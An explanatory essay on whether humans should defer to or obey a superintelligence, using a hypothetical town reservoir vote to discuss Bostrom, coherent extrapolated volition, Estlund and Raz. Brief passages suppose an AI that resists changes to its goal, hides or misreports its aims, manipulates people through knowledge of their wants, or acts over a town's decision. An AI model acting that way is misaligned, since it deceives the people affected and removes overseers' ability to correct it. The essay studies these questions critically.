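# Should humanity defer to a superior intelligence that judges human reactions and preferences?

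## What it means to defer to, or be judged by, a more capable agent

People rely every day on others who know more than they do. Patients accept diagnoses they cannot check, and clients trust their lawyers' interpretation of statutes they have never read. Philosophers study when it is reasonable to depend on others for knowledge in social epistemology, and who may give orders to whom in political philosophy. Writers in both fields mostly have human beings in mind, and a human expert in one subject, such as virology, usually has to rely on other experts outside it.

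A superior intelligence is an agent, artificial or not, that reasons much better than humans in nearly every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "superintelligence". Its expertise might extend to human beings themselves, so it could claim to know what people want, judge which of their reactions are mistaken, and tell them what they should do.

The idea that those who know best should govern is old. The political theorist Robert Dahl called it guardianship, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, regards his critique of it as the most sustained modern one. Dahl argued in part that no identifiable group of people has ever shown the competence guardianship requires. A superior intelligence might show it, which would remove that part of his argument. Little has been written on this newer version of the problem. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference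 to AI*, counts only a few philosophers who have applied social epistemology to deference to AI, and Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, finds very few authors, if any, who ask how a superintelligence would regard humans. Most of the tools for analyzing it therefore come from older debates about doctors, states and consumers.

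### A town votes on a reservoir

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 voters decide 620 to 380 against building a reservoir in a nearby valley. A far more capable agent studies the result and reports that 300 of the objections come only from an attachment to the status quo that the objectors would disown on reflection. It concludes that those 300 voters would then support the reservoir, making the vote 680 to 320 in favor, and recommends building it.

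A majority takes 501 votes, so only 121 of the 300 need to change their minds, and the agent could be wrong about 179 of them without changing the outcome. But counting 680 votes also means assuming that voters who give up this objection have no other, and that all 380 supporters would still be supporters after the same reflection. If some of them voted yes because they like anything new, or because a contractor's brochure impressed them, the total falls.

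The agent has already done three things in this story, and it could go on to do a fourth.

| What the agent does | In the town | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | "After reflection, 680 of you would approve" | Should we believe it? |
| Advises | "You should build" | Should we act on its word? |
| Classifies | "These 300 objections are mere attachment to the status quo" | Does its judgement wrong us? |
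| Rules | "You must build" (it has not said this) | Do we owe it obedience? |

A friend who knows you well may predict that you will regret taking a new job, advise you to turn it down, and classify your enthusiasm as a response to flattery. If he called the employer and declined on your behalf, that would be a different kind of act, and his being right about the job would not excuse it.

The pairing in the table is a little too simple for classification, which means assigning a person or a reaction to a category that then guides how others treat it. A classification is also a claim, so people have to ask whether to believe it as well as whether it wrongs them. In its sentence about the 300, the agent says why they voted no, predicts that they would disown that reason, and, with the word "mere", judges that the reason should not count. A voter could agree that she is attached to the valley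 as it is and still think her attachment should count.

Classifying a reaction also differs from judging the person who has it. Van Belle imagines the more serious kind of judgement, in which a superintelligence looks at how humans have behaved and decides what rights, protections and resources to allow them. That decision concerns moral status, or how much a being's interests and claims count in their own right. His answers are guesses, and he says that no empirical evidence supports them. The town's agent has graded 300 objections without judging the moral status of the people who made them, though they may not feel the difference.

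### Believing and obeying

Epistemic deference means adopting another agent's belief because that agent is more likely to be right. The standard example is a patient accepting a doctor's diagnosis. The doctor is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls a theoretical authority, someone whose judgement gives the patient a reason to believe something.

Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A very wide gap also causes trouble, because the layperson may no longer be able to follow the expert well enough to learn anything. Jäger repeats an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor who used to give sane advice tells you one day to take 4,000 pills, and you should stop treating her as your authority. That is easy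 to do with a human doctor, but an agent far more capable than us might occasionally give correct advice that sounds just as absurd.

Philosophers disagree about what deferring does to the reasons you already had. Preemptionists such as Zagzebski hold that the authority's view should replace those reasons. Lange defends a "total evidence" view, on which the authority's view is a further reason, possibly a very heavy one, to weigh alongside your own. Suppose a voter knows that her neighbour, whom the agent counts among the 300, voted no because the reservoir would flood his orchard. A preemptionist would tell her to set this aside, since the agent is more reliable than she is. Lange would let her keep weighing it if the agent plausibly never considered it. He would also have her hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the field in which the agent has proved itself, if there are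 signs of bias or recurring error, or if a comparably reliable authority disagrees. Otherwise, even on his view, she should defer by default. Whether she should defer here therefore depends largely on whether any agent has proved itself at judging what these people would want on reflection.

Practical authority is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply. If a judge orders you to pay for your neighbour's fence, for example, you owe the money, though you may still believe she misread the evidence. The political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described obedience in this sense as doing what someone tells you because he tells you to.

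Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of how an authority's order works, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks into two parts. The order is a reason to act, whatever its content, and also a reason not to act on certain other considerations. When a manager assigns a task, the employee should stop acting on the thought that another task would be more efficient. But concerns that the task is dangerous or immoral may lie outside the manager's authority, in which case the employee can still act on them.

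Ruling has weaker forms than this. An agent might be justified in enforcing a decision even if nobody had a duty to obey the agent or to stay out of its way. If the agent diverted a river to save the town from a fatal drought, we might think it acted permissibly but had no right to give the townspeople orders.

Neither belief nor obedience requires the other. Jäger cites the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that one can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right thing, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. A patient who believes all of her surgeon's prognosis still breaks no duty by refusing the operation. Some positions combine the two kinds of authority. The head of a fire department has the power to command because of what she knows about fires, but also because someone appointed her. A bystander who knew even more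 about fires could offer advice but would have no power to command.

An agent that says "build the reservoir" could be giving advice or an order. The difference is the relationship the speaker claims to have with the listener. A command, as Adams puts it in an article on practical authority, demands deference and signals that the demand is justified, and people are not usually in a relationship where one of them can demand deference unilaterally.

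### Three meanings of "what people want"

Stated preferences are what people say they want. Revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. Idealised preferences are what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Someone who says he wants to save more for old age but leaves his pension contribution at his employer's default has stated one preference and revealed another. We can't know for certain from either what he would want after studying the figures.

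*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) treats this gap as an economic problem. It separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from "normative" preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ under five conditions: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Several of these apply to the pension and also to the ballot, since a reservoir is complicated, most voters have never lived beside one, and its benefits may take decades to arrive. This gives the agent's report some initial plausibility but doesn't help identify 300 particular people. The paper also treats informed preferences as only one line of evidence about someone's interests, alongside others such as what the person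 reports, so even perfect knowledge of the idealised vote might not fully capture those interests.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that ethics and welfare economics should go by people's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best one, but only medicine A would help him. Ron's informed preference is therefore for A, and Harsanyi called his actual preference for B "mistaken". He set aside other preferences as "spurious", such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands all day, or a fashionable taste that someone has pretended to have for so long that he believes in it.

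This is already a scheme for sorting people's reactions, but the 300 objectors fit it badly. Ron has a fact wrong, while the objectors may have every fact about the reservoir right, and nobody suggests that they voted under a compulsion. To call their preference mistaken in Harsanyi's sense, the agent has to claim that they failed to make "full use" of their information, and it is far less clear what that means than what it means to be wrong about a drug.

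Harsanyi also granted that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that no one can observe directly. In hard cases, he went back to the person. He held that whether an addict would be better off without his drug depends on the addict's own well-considered judgement. He also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to not thinking clearly. An outsider who reasoned from the typical patient might well have judged that refusal mistaken. The agent in the town has predicted what the 300 would say if someone went back to them, without going back to any of them itself.

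### What the town can accept and what it can refuse

Even if the forecast is true and 680 people would vote yes after a month of honest discussion, the recommendation still depends on the premise that the town should do what most of its people would want on reflection. A voter can accept the forecast and still reject that premise. She might think that the 320 who would still object include the families whose houses stand in the valley, and that a majority of any size does not settle what the town may do to them. Or she might think that people's reflective preferences should count only after they have formed them, so the town should hold the discussion first and then vote again.

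Her brother also accepts the forecast and the recommendation, and would vote for the reservoir. He can still deny that the agent has the authority to decide. If it sent in the diggers overnight, he could say that building the reservoir was right but that the agent had no authority to order it. The town's silence after the report would not have given it that authority either. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who comes in through a boardroom window and proposes a date for the next meeting. If the directors say nothing, they have not consented, because he was in no position to make the proposal.

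The reverse is also possible. If the town had earlier used a procedure everyone accepted to give the agent the final say on water, a voter might owe it compliance even if she thought its forecast wrong and its advice poor, much as she would owe compliance to the judge.

People tend to take one or more of five positions on such an agent. Some would defer because the better judge is more likely to be right, an idea Bostrom turned into a principle. Others would take its advice but keep the decision, because superior knowledge does not by itself confer authority. A third group would refuse for the sake of freedom. They follow the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose theory, as Rost applies it, implies that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates citizens who cannot effectively contest what it does. Others would refuse out of loyalty to humanity, a partiality that Bernard Williams,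 in “The Human Prejudice”, thought we need not justify from any standpoint beyond our own. Finally, some object to the sorting itself, and would do so even if all 300 labels were accurate, because they think the agent had no right to treat their neighbours' votes as symptoms.

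## The case for deferring: a better judge is more often right

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended people's ordinary reliance on human experts to superintelligence, and called the result the principle of epistemic deference. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A future superintelligence's beliefs are, probably and on most topics, more likely to be true than ours.
2. If another agent's beliefs on a topic are more likely to be true than ours, we should defer to its opinion on that topic.
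3. So we should defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible.

Bostrom left premise 2 unstated, presumably because it seems obvious. Premise 1 nearly follows from the meaning of "superintelligence", and the words "probably" and "on most topics" allow exceptions, such as what you dreamed last night. The EA Forum entry *Principle of epistemic deference* calls the principle a rule of thumb. The conclusion covers only what to believe and doesn't give the agent a right to command.

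The principle would be of limited use to the town if ethics were one of the exceptions. Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Where ethical questions have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a better reasoner should get more of them right. He made the same claim about predicting the results of policies.

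Bostrom also used the idea to argue for delegating the choice of values. The people who build a superintelligence have to give it a goal, and in 2014 he pointed out that they may not know what they truly want, or what is morally right. If they write down their best guess, they may make their present mistakes permanent. If people had faced this choice in 1700, many would have written in a defence of slavery. Bostrom would have the builders leave some of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence, which might see past their confusions. In the 2003 paper, for example, he suggests asking it how we would have evaluated various outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. The agent answers a small question of this kind when it reports on the 300 objectors.

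### When to let an expert choose for you

The simplest formal rule for treating someone as an expert is that, given that the expert's credence (degree of confidence) in a claim is x, yours should be x too. If π stands for your probabilities and P for the expert's, then for any claim q:

π(q | P(q) = x) = x

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and you know nothing else about tomorrow's weather, you should be 70% confident of rain. Philosophers call rules like this Reflection principles.

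*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain that it is the expert. Suppose the town decides to adopt all the opinions of whoever is the best judge of reservoirs, and the agent is only 70% sure that it is the best judge. On the supposition that the agent is the best judge, the town must be 100% confident that it is, but Reflection requires the town to copy the agent's 70%. An agent that was certain it was the best judge would avoid this contradiction, but few people would trust it more for being certain.

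A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This rule is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with two possibilities in which the expert always assigns 80% probability to the false one. Because the expert's opinions differ between the two possibilities, learning which opinions it holds would reveal the truth. The expert therefore satisfies the rule, but anyone who bet according to its actual opinions would lose every time.

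They define deference in terms of decisions. You defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own, as if you were giving the expert power of attorney. They prove that you have this preference exactly when you meet a condition they call Total Trust: if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should then be at least t.

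Total Trust doesn't require you to adopt the expert's estimates. Suppose you are undecided between two possibilities, and you know that the expert will be 90% confident of the first if it is true and 80% confident of the second if that is true. If the expert reports 90% confidence in the first, you should become certain of it, and so more confident than the expert. Yet before hearing the estimate, you would gladly let this expert bet for you. Dorst and colleagues also prove that you prefer to let an expert bet for you exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This result defends premise 2 much more precisely than the analogy with human experts does.

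You can also trust an expert on one subject only. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella but not whether you throw out last week's bananas. The expert can even be somewhat overconfident. *Local trust*, a blog post on the same theory, describes an expert, Alice, who is too confident when she says 75%, but you would still do better letting her choose than choosing yourself. So the town wouldn't need an agent that was right about everything or that stated its confidence perfectly.

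The theorem assumes that the expert chooses according to your goals. Its payoffs are those of the person who defers, and the expert supplies only the probabilities. A skilled poker player has a better idea than you of what everyone at the table is holding, but if she is playing against you, you shouldn't let her play your hand.

If the town deferred in this way, it would use the agent's probabilities for droughts, floods and costs, but weigh the orchard and the houses as the townspeople do. The agent's report also includes a claim about how the townspeople would weigh these things after reflection, and a theorem about probabilities can't show whether they should use those weights or their present ones.

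### The reservoir in numbers

Suppose that, before anyone gives an opinion, building the reservoir is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose also that a majority of the town gets such questions right 65% of the time, the agent gets them right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent given the right answer. Imagine 2,000 such questions, and that building is the right choice in half of them.

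- In the 1,000 cases where building is right, the agent says yes and the town votes no 315 times (90% of 350).
- In the 1,000 cases where building is wrong, the agent says yes and the town votes no 65 times (10% of 650).

This disagreement therefore comes up 380 times, and building is right in 315 of them, or about 83%.

A preemptionist, who lets the authority's view replace her own reasons, would rely on the agent's word alone and put the probability that the reservoir is right at 90%. Someone who weighs all the evidence, as Lange recommends, would also count the vote and lower the probability to 83%. Either way, a voter who opposed the reservoir only because she thought it was probably a mistake should now think it is probably right.

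The agent in the story had studied the vote before it reported, so its errors may not be independent of the town's. Even so, it would still be right in most of their disagreements. The share would be 78% if the agent and the town never made a mistake on the same question, and 100% if the agent made mistakes only on questions the town also got wrong, because every disagreement would then be the town's error.

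The other assumptions matter more. With an agent that is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the figure drops from 83% to 56%. If four in five proposed reservoirs were mistakes, it would be 55% even with the 90% agent. It is also hard to see how the town could establish that an agent is right 90% of the time. It could check the agent's past forecasts of water levels and building costs, but it has no known correct answers against which to check judgments about whether a town should flood a valley.

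Even if the judge has an 83% chance of being right, the town should refuse to flood the valley if wrongly flooding it would be more than about five times as bad as wrongly leaving it dry. That is quite possible, since the town can build next year if it waits, but it can't easily get the valley back.

### Deferring to what we would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a way to give a superintelligence our goals without first having to write them down. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

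The proposal is that a superintelligence should begin by acting on the volition of humankind as a whole. To work this out, it would predict what we would want under four changes:

- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
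- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. His volition therefore leaves out the murder.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* The prediction would include how people influence one another, instead of imagining each person deciding alone in a padded cell.

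The superintelligence would act only where the resulting wishes cohere, and would count only the parts of people's personalities that they would want counted. Coherence depends on how strong and settled preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. In the town, turning 380 votes into 680 would therefore not be enough. The agent would also have to consider how strongly the remaining 320 people objected, because if they were firmly and intensely opposed to losing the valley, they might outweigh 680 who mildly favored a reservoir.

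Yudkowsky also wanted the superintelligence to be slower to act on a predicted "yes" than on a predicted "no". If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons beyond us, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. The further a prediction goes beyond what people would readily agree to if someone explained it, the more agreement it needs to justify a specific action. Flooding a valley is a very specific action, so by this standard the agent would need much better evidence to recommend the reservoir than to warn the town against one.

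This differs from the deference in Bostrom's principle. The superintelligence makes the prediction, but people defer to wiser versions of themselves, so in theory they keep their own values. In practice, they have to trust that the prediction is really about them. Yudkowsky remarks that a process could be called extrapolation even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves.

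He therefore wanted human checks. If people's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, the young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. He also considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the final outcome and could veto it. If the outcome did reflect what wiser versions of us would want, the veto would let a less wise person overrule them. But a veto makes sense as protection against the potted plant, provided the Last Judge could tell the two cases apart.

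Yudkowsky did not offer any of this as a rule for ordinary life. He thought that between humans, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He expected different precautions to apply to a superintelligence, but if the 300 would disown their objection as soon as they heard an explanation, giving them one would take little effort.

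According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because he had conflated a procedure for starting off a superintelligence with a description of a good world to live in. In a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. Others doubt that the extrapolated wishes of different people would agree, or even that one person's would settle on a single answer.

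*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic difficulty that we have no theory of what kinds of things can become wise. A program that imitates someone's social media posts might run for a thousand years and produce more posts but no wisdom. A detailed model of a voter would be much better, but we don't know what it would have to include for its conclusions after long reflection to deserve more weight than the voter's current views.

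### Deferring to whoever is already out there

If greater ability is a reason to defer, it shouldn't matter whether humans built the abler agent. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) extends the argument to what he calls the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. It might consist of galactic civilizations, the creators of a simulation we live in, other superintelligences, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because a big enough universe would probably contain many advanced civilizations. Its members may have norms, and he argues that we would have reason to respect those norms and to build a superintelligence that respects them too.

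Some of these reasons are prudential, since the host might treat us better or worse depending on how we behave. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. Cosmic norms might be part of morality. Or we might owe the host the sort of consideration we owe other people, as when you leave the window open in a train's sleeping compartment because everyone else wants it open, even though you are strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's agreement, the host probably knows them better than we do. He asks why our own species, "with its idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history", would be more reliable about morality than a typical member of the host.

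That last reason applies the principle of epistemic deference to a different superior. It is hard to act on because nobody has heard from the host. Bostrom suggests imagining how our situation would look from outside, and keeping our options open until we know more. He also expects a superintelligence to be better than us at working out the norms, so in practice humanity would be deferring to its own AI about what other agents want. In the extreme case, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

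*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) argues that Bostrom's case needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences would want and whether alien minds would be rational, expand, and come to think alike. Many advanced civilizations might not want to influence anyone else.

The argument also requires that such civilizations exist, care about what happens here, agree on norms, have norms that give us reasons to act, and leave us some way to find out what the norms are. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be about a 33% chance that all of them held. That might still be enough to make deferring prudent if the stakes were high. But it gives much less support to the comparison with the train, because the other passengers have asked for the window to stay open and the host has not asked us for anything.

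Bostrom also defines the host by whose preferences dominate, and a being could dominate the cosmos without being good.

### Intelligence without good will

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might not have good values. In 2003, he wrote that its goal could be to serve humanity, but could equally be to make as many paperclips as possible, and that it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. In 2014, he warned against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolent concern for others. Its designers would have to give it good values, and they might fail.

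This doesn't make premise 1 false. A superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could still have more accurate beliefs about ethics than we do, just as a con man may understand what honesty requires. It might also know better than we do what we want, and use that knowledge to manipulate us. But we can defer only to the opinions an agent reports, and an agent with other goals may not report what it believes.

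Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the town's agent wants the reservoir for reasons of its own and would recommend it whether or not building is right. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that building is right falls from 83% to 64%. Making the agent more intelligent could raise that only to about 73%, even if the agent were never wrong when honest, because the town still couldn't tell an honest yes from a dishonest one.

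Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a clearly defined friendly goal would not deliberately get rid of it, because becoming unfriendly would make the goal harder to achieve. Similarly, a true friend would not take a pill that made him want to hurt you. This is reassuring only if the goal was friendly from the start, and the builders can't establish that by asking the superintelligence, since an unfriendly one would also have good reason to say its goal was friendly.

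So the case for deferring depends on whether humans have good reason to trust the superintelligence, which they have to judge for themselves. Its intelligence doesn't give them such a reason, but if they have one, they can leave many of the details of ethics to it.

### Whether there is anything to be an expert on

Even if the town had good reason to think the agent honest and well-meaning, the 83% figure would still depend on the assumption that "the town should build the reservoir" can be true or false. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, an agent could be more accurate about ethics in roughly the way that a doctor can be more accurate about pneumonia. Many philosophers disagree. Expressivists, for example, hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes such as approval. On a simple version of that view, the agent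 could no more be right 90% of the time about what the town should do than about whether to cheer.

Bostrom allowed for this by limiting his claim to questions that have correct answers. Realism alone wouldn't be enough to support the claim, because the answers must also be reachable through reasoning and evidence. If moral facts existed but people could grasp them only through, say, a kind of sympathy that the agent lacked, its other abilities might not help it.

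Even if there are no moral facts, an agent could still be an expert on a great deal. It could know whether the reservoir would prevent a drought, and notice that a voter's objection to this reservoir contradicts her support for the last one. It could also know what she would want if she were better informed, which is why coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require moral realism.

For someone who rejects moral realism, though, deferring to the agent means something more limited. Suppose it correctly tells a voter that she would care less about the orchard after a month's reflection. If she is a realist, she could take this as evidence that the orchard matters less than she thought, provided that reflection tends to bring people closer to the moral truth. If she rejects realism, she has learned how reflection would change her concerns, but she still has to decide whether to act on those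 concerns or her current ones.

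## The case for taking advice but keeping the decision

A voter in the town can accept everything in the case for deferring and still refuse to put the agent in charge. She believes the agent is honest, and she takes its recommendation as a reason to think the reservoir is probably a good idea. But she denies that either belief settles who should decide.

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, defends this position without playing down what experts know. He breaks the argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, into three claims:

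1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people reached them.
2. A few people know those standards better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else.

Some theorists of democracy attack the first claim. Estlund thinks they give up too much, because someone who campaigns for civil rights laws on the grounds that they are just would then be confused about what she is doing. He also accepts the second claim, which requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone is infallible. He rejects the third, because someone may know exactly what a town should do without that settling who should rule it. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

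Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent, even though we let doctors decide a great deal because of what they know. A better surgeon couldn't take over without your consent. But most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

### Who has to accept the expert

Estlund uses religion to show why expertise isn't enough to justify rule. Suppose one religion is true and has consequences for what the state should do. If those who know best should rule, its believers should rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the believers have this knowledge. He thinks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, Catholic doctrine might not justify coercing atheists.

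He therefore proposes that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified, but some are too crazy or vicious to count. For example, a man who believes that his race has a right to rule other races can't defeat a justification by rejecting it. Estlund gives no complete list of what disqualifies a view, and fills in the details as his argument needs them.

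For the agent to rule on the reservoir, then, everyone with a qualified point of view would have to be able to accept that it is wiser than the town about such decisions. Estlund expects claims like this to fail among human beings, because no one is so obviously wiser that every reasonable person would admit it. A superior intelligence might come closer. If it had predicted the town's rainfall correctly for thirty years, a voter who insisted that it knew nothing about rain would be hard to count as qualified. But another voter, neither crazy nor vicious, might doubt that it knows what the valley is worth to the people who live there, because it has no such record on that question. On Estlund's view, her doubt is enough to block its authority over it.

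One objection is that the requirement may also rule out democracy, since people can reasonably doubt the wisdom of majorities. Estlund replies that democracy does have to meet the requirement, but that epistocracy has something extra to justify. The 380 who lost this vote may win the next one, whereas under the agent's rule the whole town would always lose any disagreement with it. If nobody can justify that arrangement to all qualified points of view, the agent has no such power by default.

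The requirement is itself a moral claim, which Estlund presents as true. A superior intelligence, as the better moral philosopher, might report that the requirement is false and that the wise may rule. A voter who followed Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference would have to take the report seriously, and might come to believe that she owed the agent obedience. She would have some reason for suspicion, like a client whose lawyer tells him that the contract lets lawyers set their own fees. But she couldn't dismiss the report just by repeating that believing and obeying are different.

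*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the book, contends that his argument doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. It also offers a more modest reason why experts shouldn't necessarily have more authority, which is that the feasible options may depend on how the decision is made. For example, residents might follow a water rationing plan they had voted for but evade the same plan if the agent imposed it. The agent would then be better at choosing among the feasible options, but those options would be worse.

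According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that being an expert doesn't entitle anyone to power over others, but he argues that society should not let uninformed and irrational people vote. If he is correct, the town's majority may have no more right to settle the matter than the agent has, but disqualifying the majority still wouldn't give the agent that right.

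The town's vote could have authority even though, on the earlier figures, the town is right 65% of the time and the agent 90%. Estlund compares a vote to a jury's verdict. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner because he thinks the jury was wrong, and neighbours shouldn't punish a man the jury acquitted. The verdict wouldn't have this authority if juries tossed coins, so its authority depends partly on trials tending to reach the truth, but not on this jury being right or on juries being the most accurate method imaginable. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way, because voting does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept. A town that is right 65% of the time could pass that test. The agent's 90% accuracy would be a good reason to listen to it, but would give it authority only if no qualified point of view could dispute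 its superiority.

### What Raz would hand over

Raz gives expertise a larger role. The problem, according to Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, is whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Wolff thought that nothing could, because authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets out Raz's theory as an answer to him. Raz calls it the service conception of authority. An authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. The theory has four parts:

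1. *Dependence.* An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If the agent wants a reservoir to cool its own computers, it fails this condition.
2. *Normal justification.* You should be more likely to act on those reasons correctly if you follow the authority's directives than if you follow your own judgement. A ship's captain in a strange harbour usually does better by following the local pilot.
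3. *Pre-emption.* The directive replaces your own judgement about those reasons. The pilot has already allowed for the tide, so a captain who corrects the course for the tide again may hit the rocks.
4. *Independence.* The matter must be one in which it is more important to act correctly than to decide for yourself. Your parents might pick you a better husband than you would, but that doesn't give them the right to pick him.

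In *The Service Conception*, Kirby counts dependence, normal justification and independence as the conditions an authority must meet. Pre-emption describes how its directives work once it meets them.

Authority of this kind can cover one subject and not another, and it can bind one person more than her neighbour. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gives the example of someone who has lived all his life beside a river and may not be subject to the government's authority over how to look after it. The town therefore has to choose which parts of the decision to hand over.

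| Part of the decision | Would the town do better by obeying? | Which matters more? | Who decides, on Raz's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How thick to make the dam | Yes, if the agent's earlier designs have held | Getting it right | The agent |
| When to open the sluices before a flood | Yes, if its forecasts have been good | Getting it right | The agent |
| What to pay the displaced families | Probably on land prices, less clearly on what a home means to its owner | Both matter | The town, using the agent's valuations |
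| Whether to flood the valley | Hard to establish | Arguably, deciding for themselves | The town |

The engineer who takes the dam's thickness from the agent shouldn't then shave off a metre because concrete is expensive, since the agent has already accounted for that cost. This is pre-emption, and it is much more demanding than taking advice. But someone can consistently accept pre-emption in the first two rows while thinking the agent has no authority over the last.

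The last row could change if the drought were going to kill people. Getting the answer right would then matter more than who gave it, and independence would no longer be a reason to leave the choice to the town. It isn't clear how bad a drought would have to be to change the row.

The agent's forecast that 680 people would vote yes is also weaker support than it looks. Dependence requires reasons that apply to people now. The coming drought is such a reason, even if nobody has noticed it. The fact that 300 people would change their minds after reflection isn't obviously one, unless they would change them because they had noticed something like the drought. In that case, the drought is the reason, and the agent could simply tell them about it.

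An agent might meet all of Raz's conditions without anyone being able to tell. Kirby asks whether Raz also assumes that people must reliably believe the conditions hold. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes the theory for requiring that people be able to form such beliefs. Rost points out that Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, only to be able to assess its track record. Even assessing its track record would be difficult if the agent were far more capable than everyone judging it.

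The philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority has to compensate for the unreliability of the people who obey, and that a policy of obedience defeats its own purpose if following it raises much the same problems as deciding for oneself. If two superior agents disagreed, one recommending a reservoir and the other new wells, the town would have to choose between them, and choosing well might require the same judgement about water and valleys that it hoped to do without.

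Raz's theory also seems not to fully account for voting. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that normal justification doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. For example, a hydrologist outvoted by her town might serve everyone's reasons better by ignoring the result, yet many people would say she still has to respect it.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

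A voter who keeps the decision might still take the agent's word for what is right. She would then be relying on moral testimony, which some philosophers find troubling even when the source is reliable. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) repeats a case from the philosopher Alison Hills about Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

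Hills thinks that mature adults have strong reasons to work out moral questions for themselves. Eleanor may now have a true belief, and may even know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding because she doesn't grasp why it is wrong. If someone offers her oysters, she can't tell whether her friend's verdict covers them, and if someone asks her to explain herself, she can only name her friend. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) considers several explanations of what is wrong with trusting moral testimony, including that we should try to gain and use moral understanding instead, and that relying on testimony may damage our character. On a Kantian version of the point, if morality requires us to do the right thing because it is right, doing it because somebody said so may fall short.

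The town would be in Eleanor's position if it accepted that flooding the valley was right without knowing why. If the agent's engineers then found that the water would also cover a graveyard, nobody in the town could say whether flooding the valley was still right.

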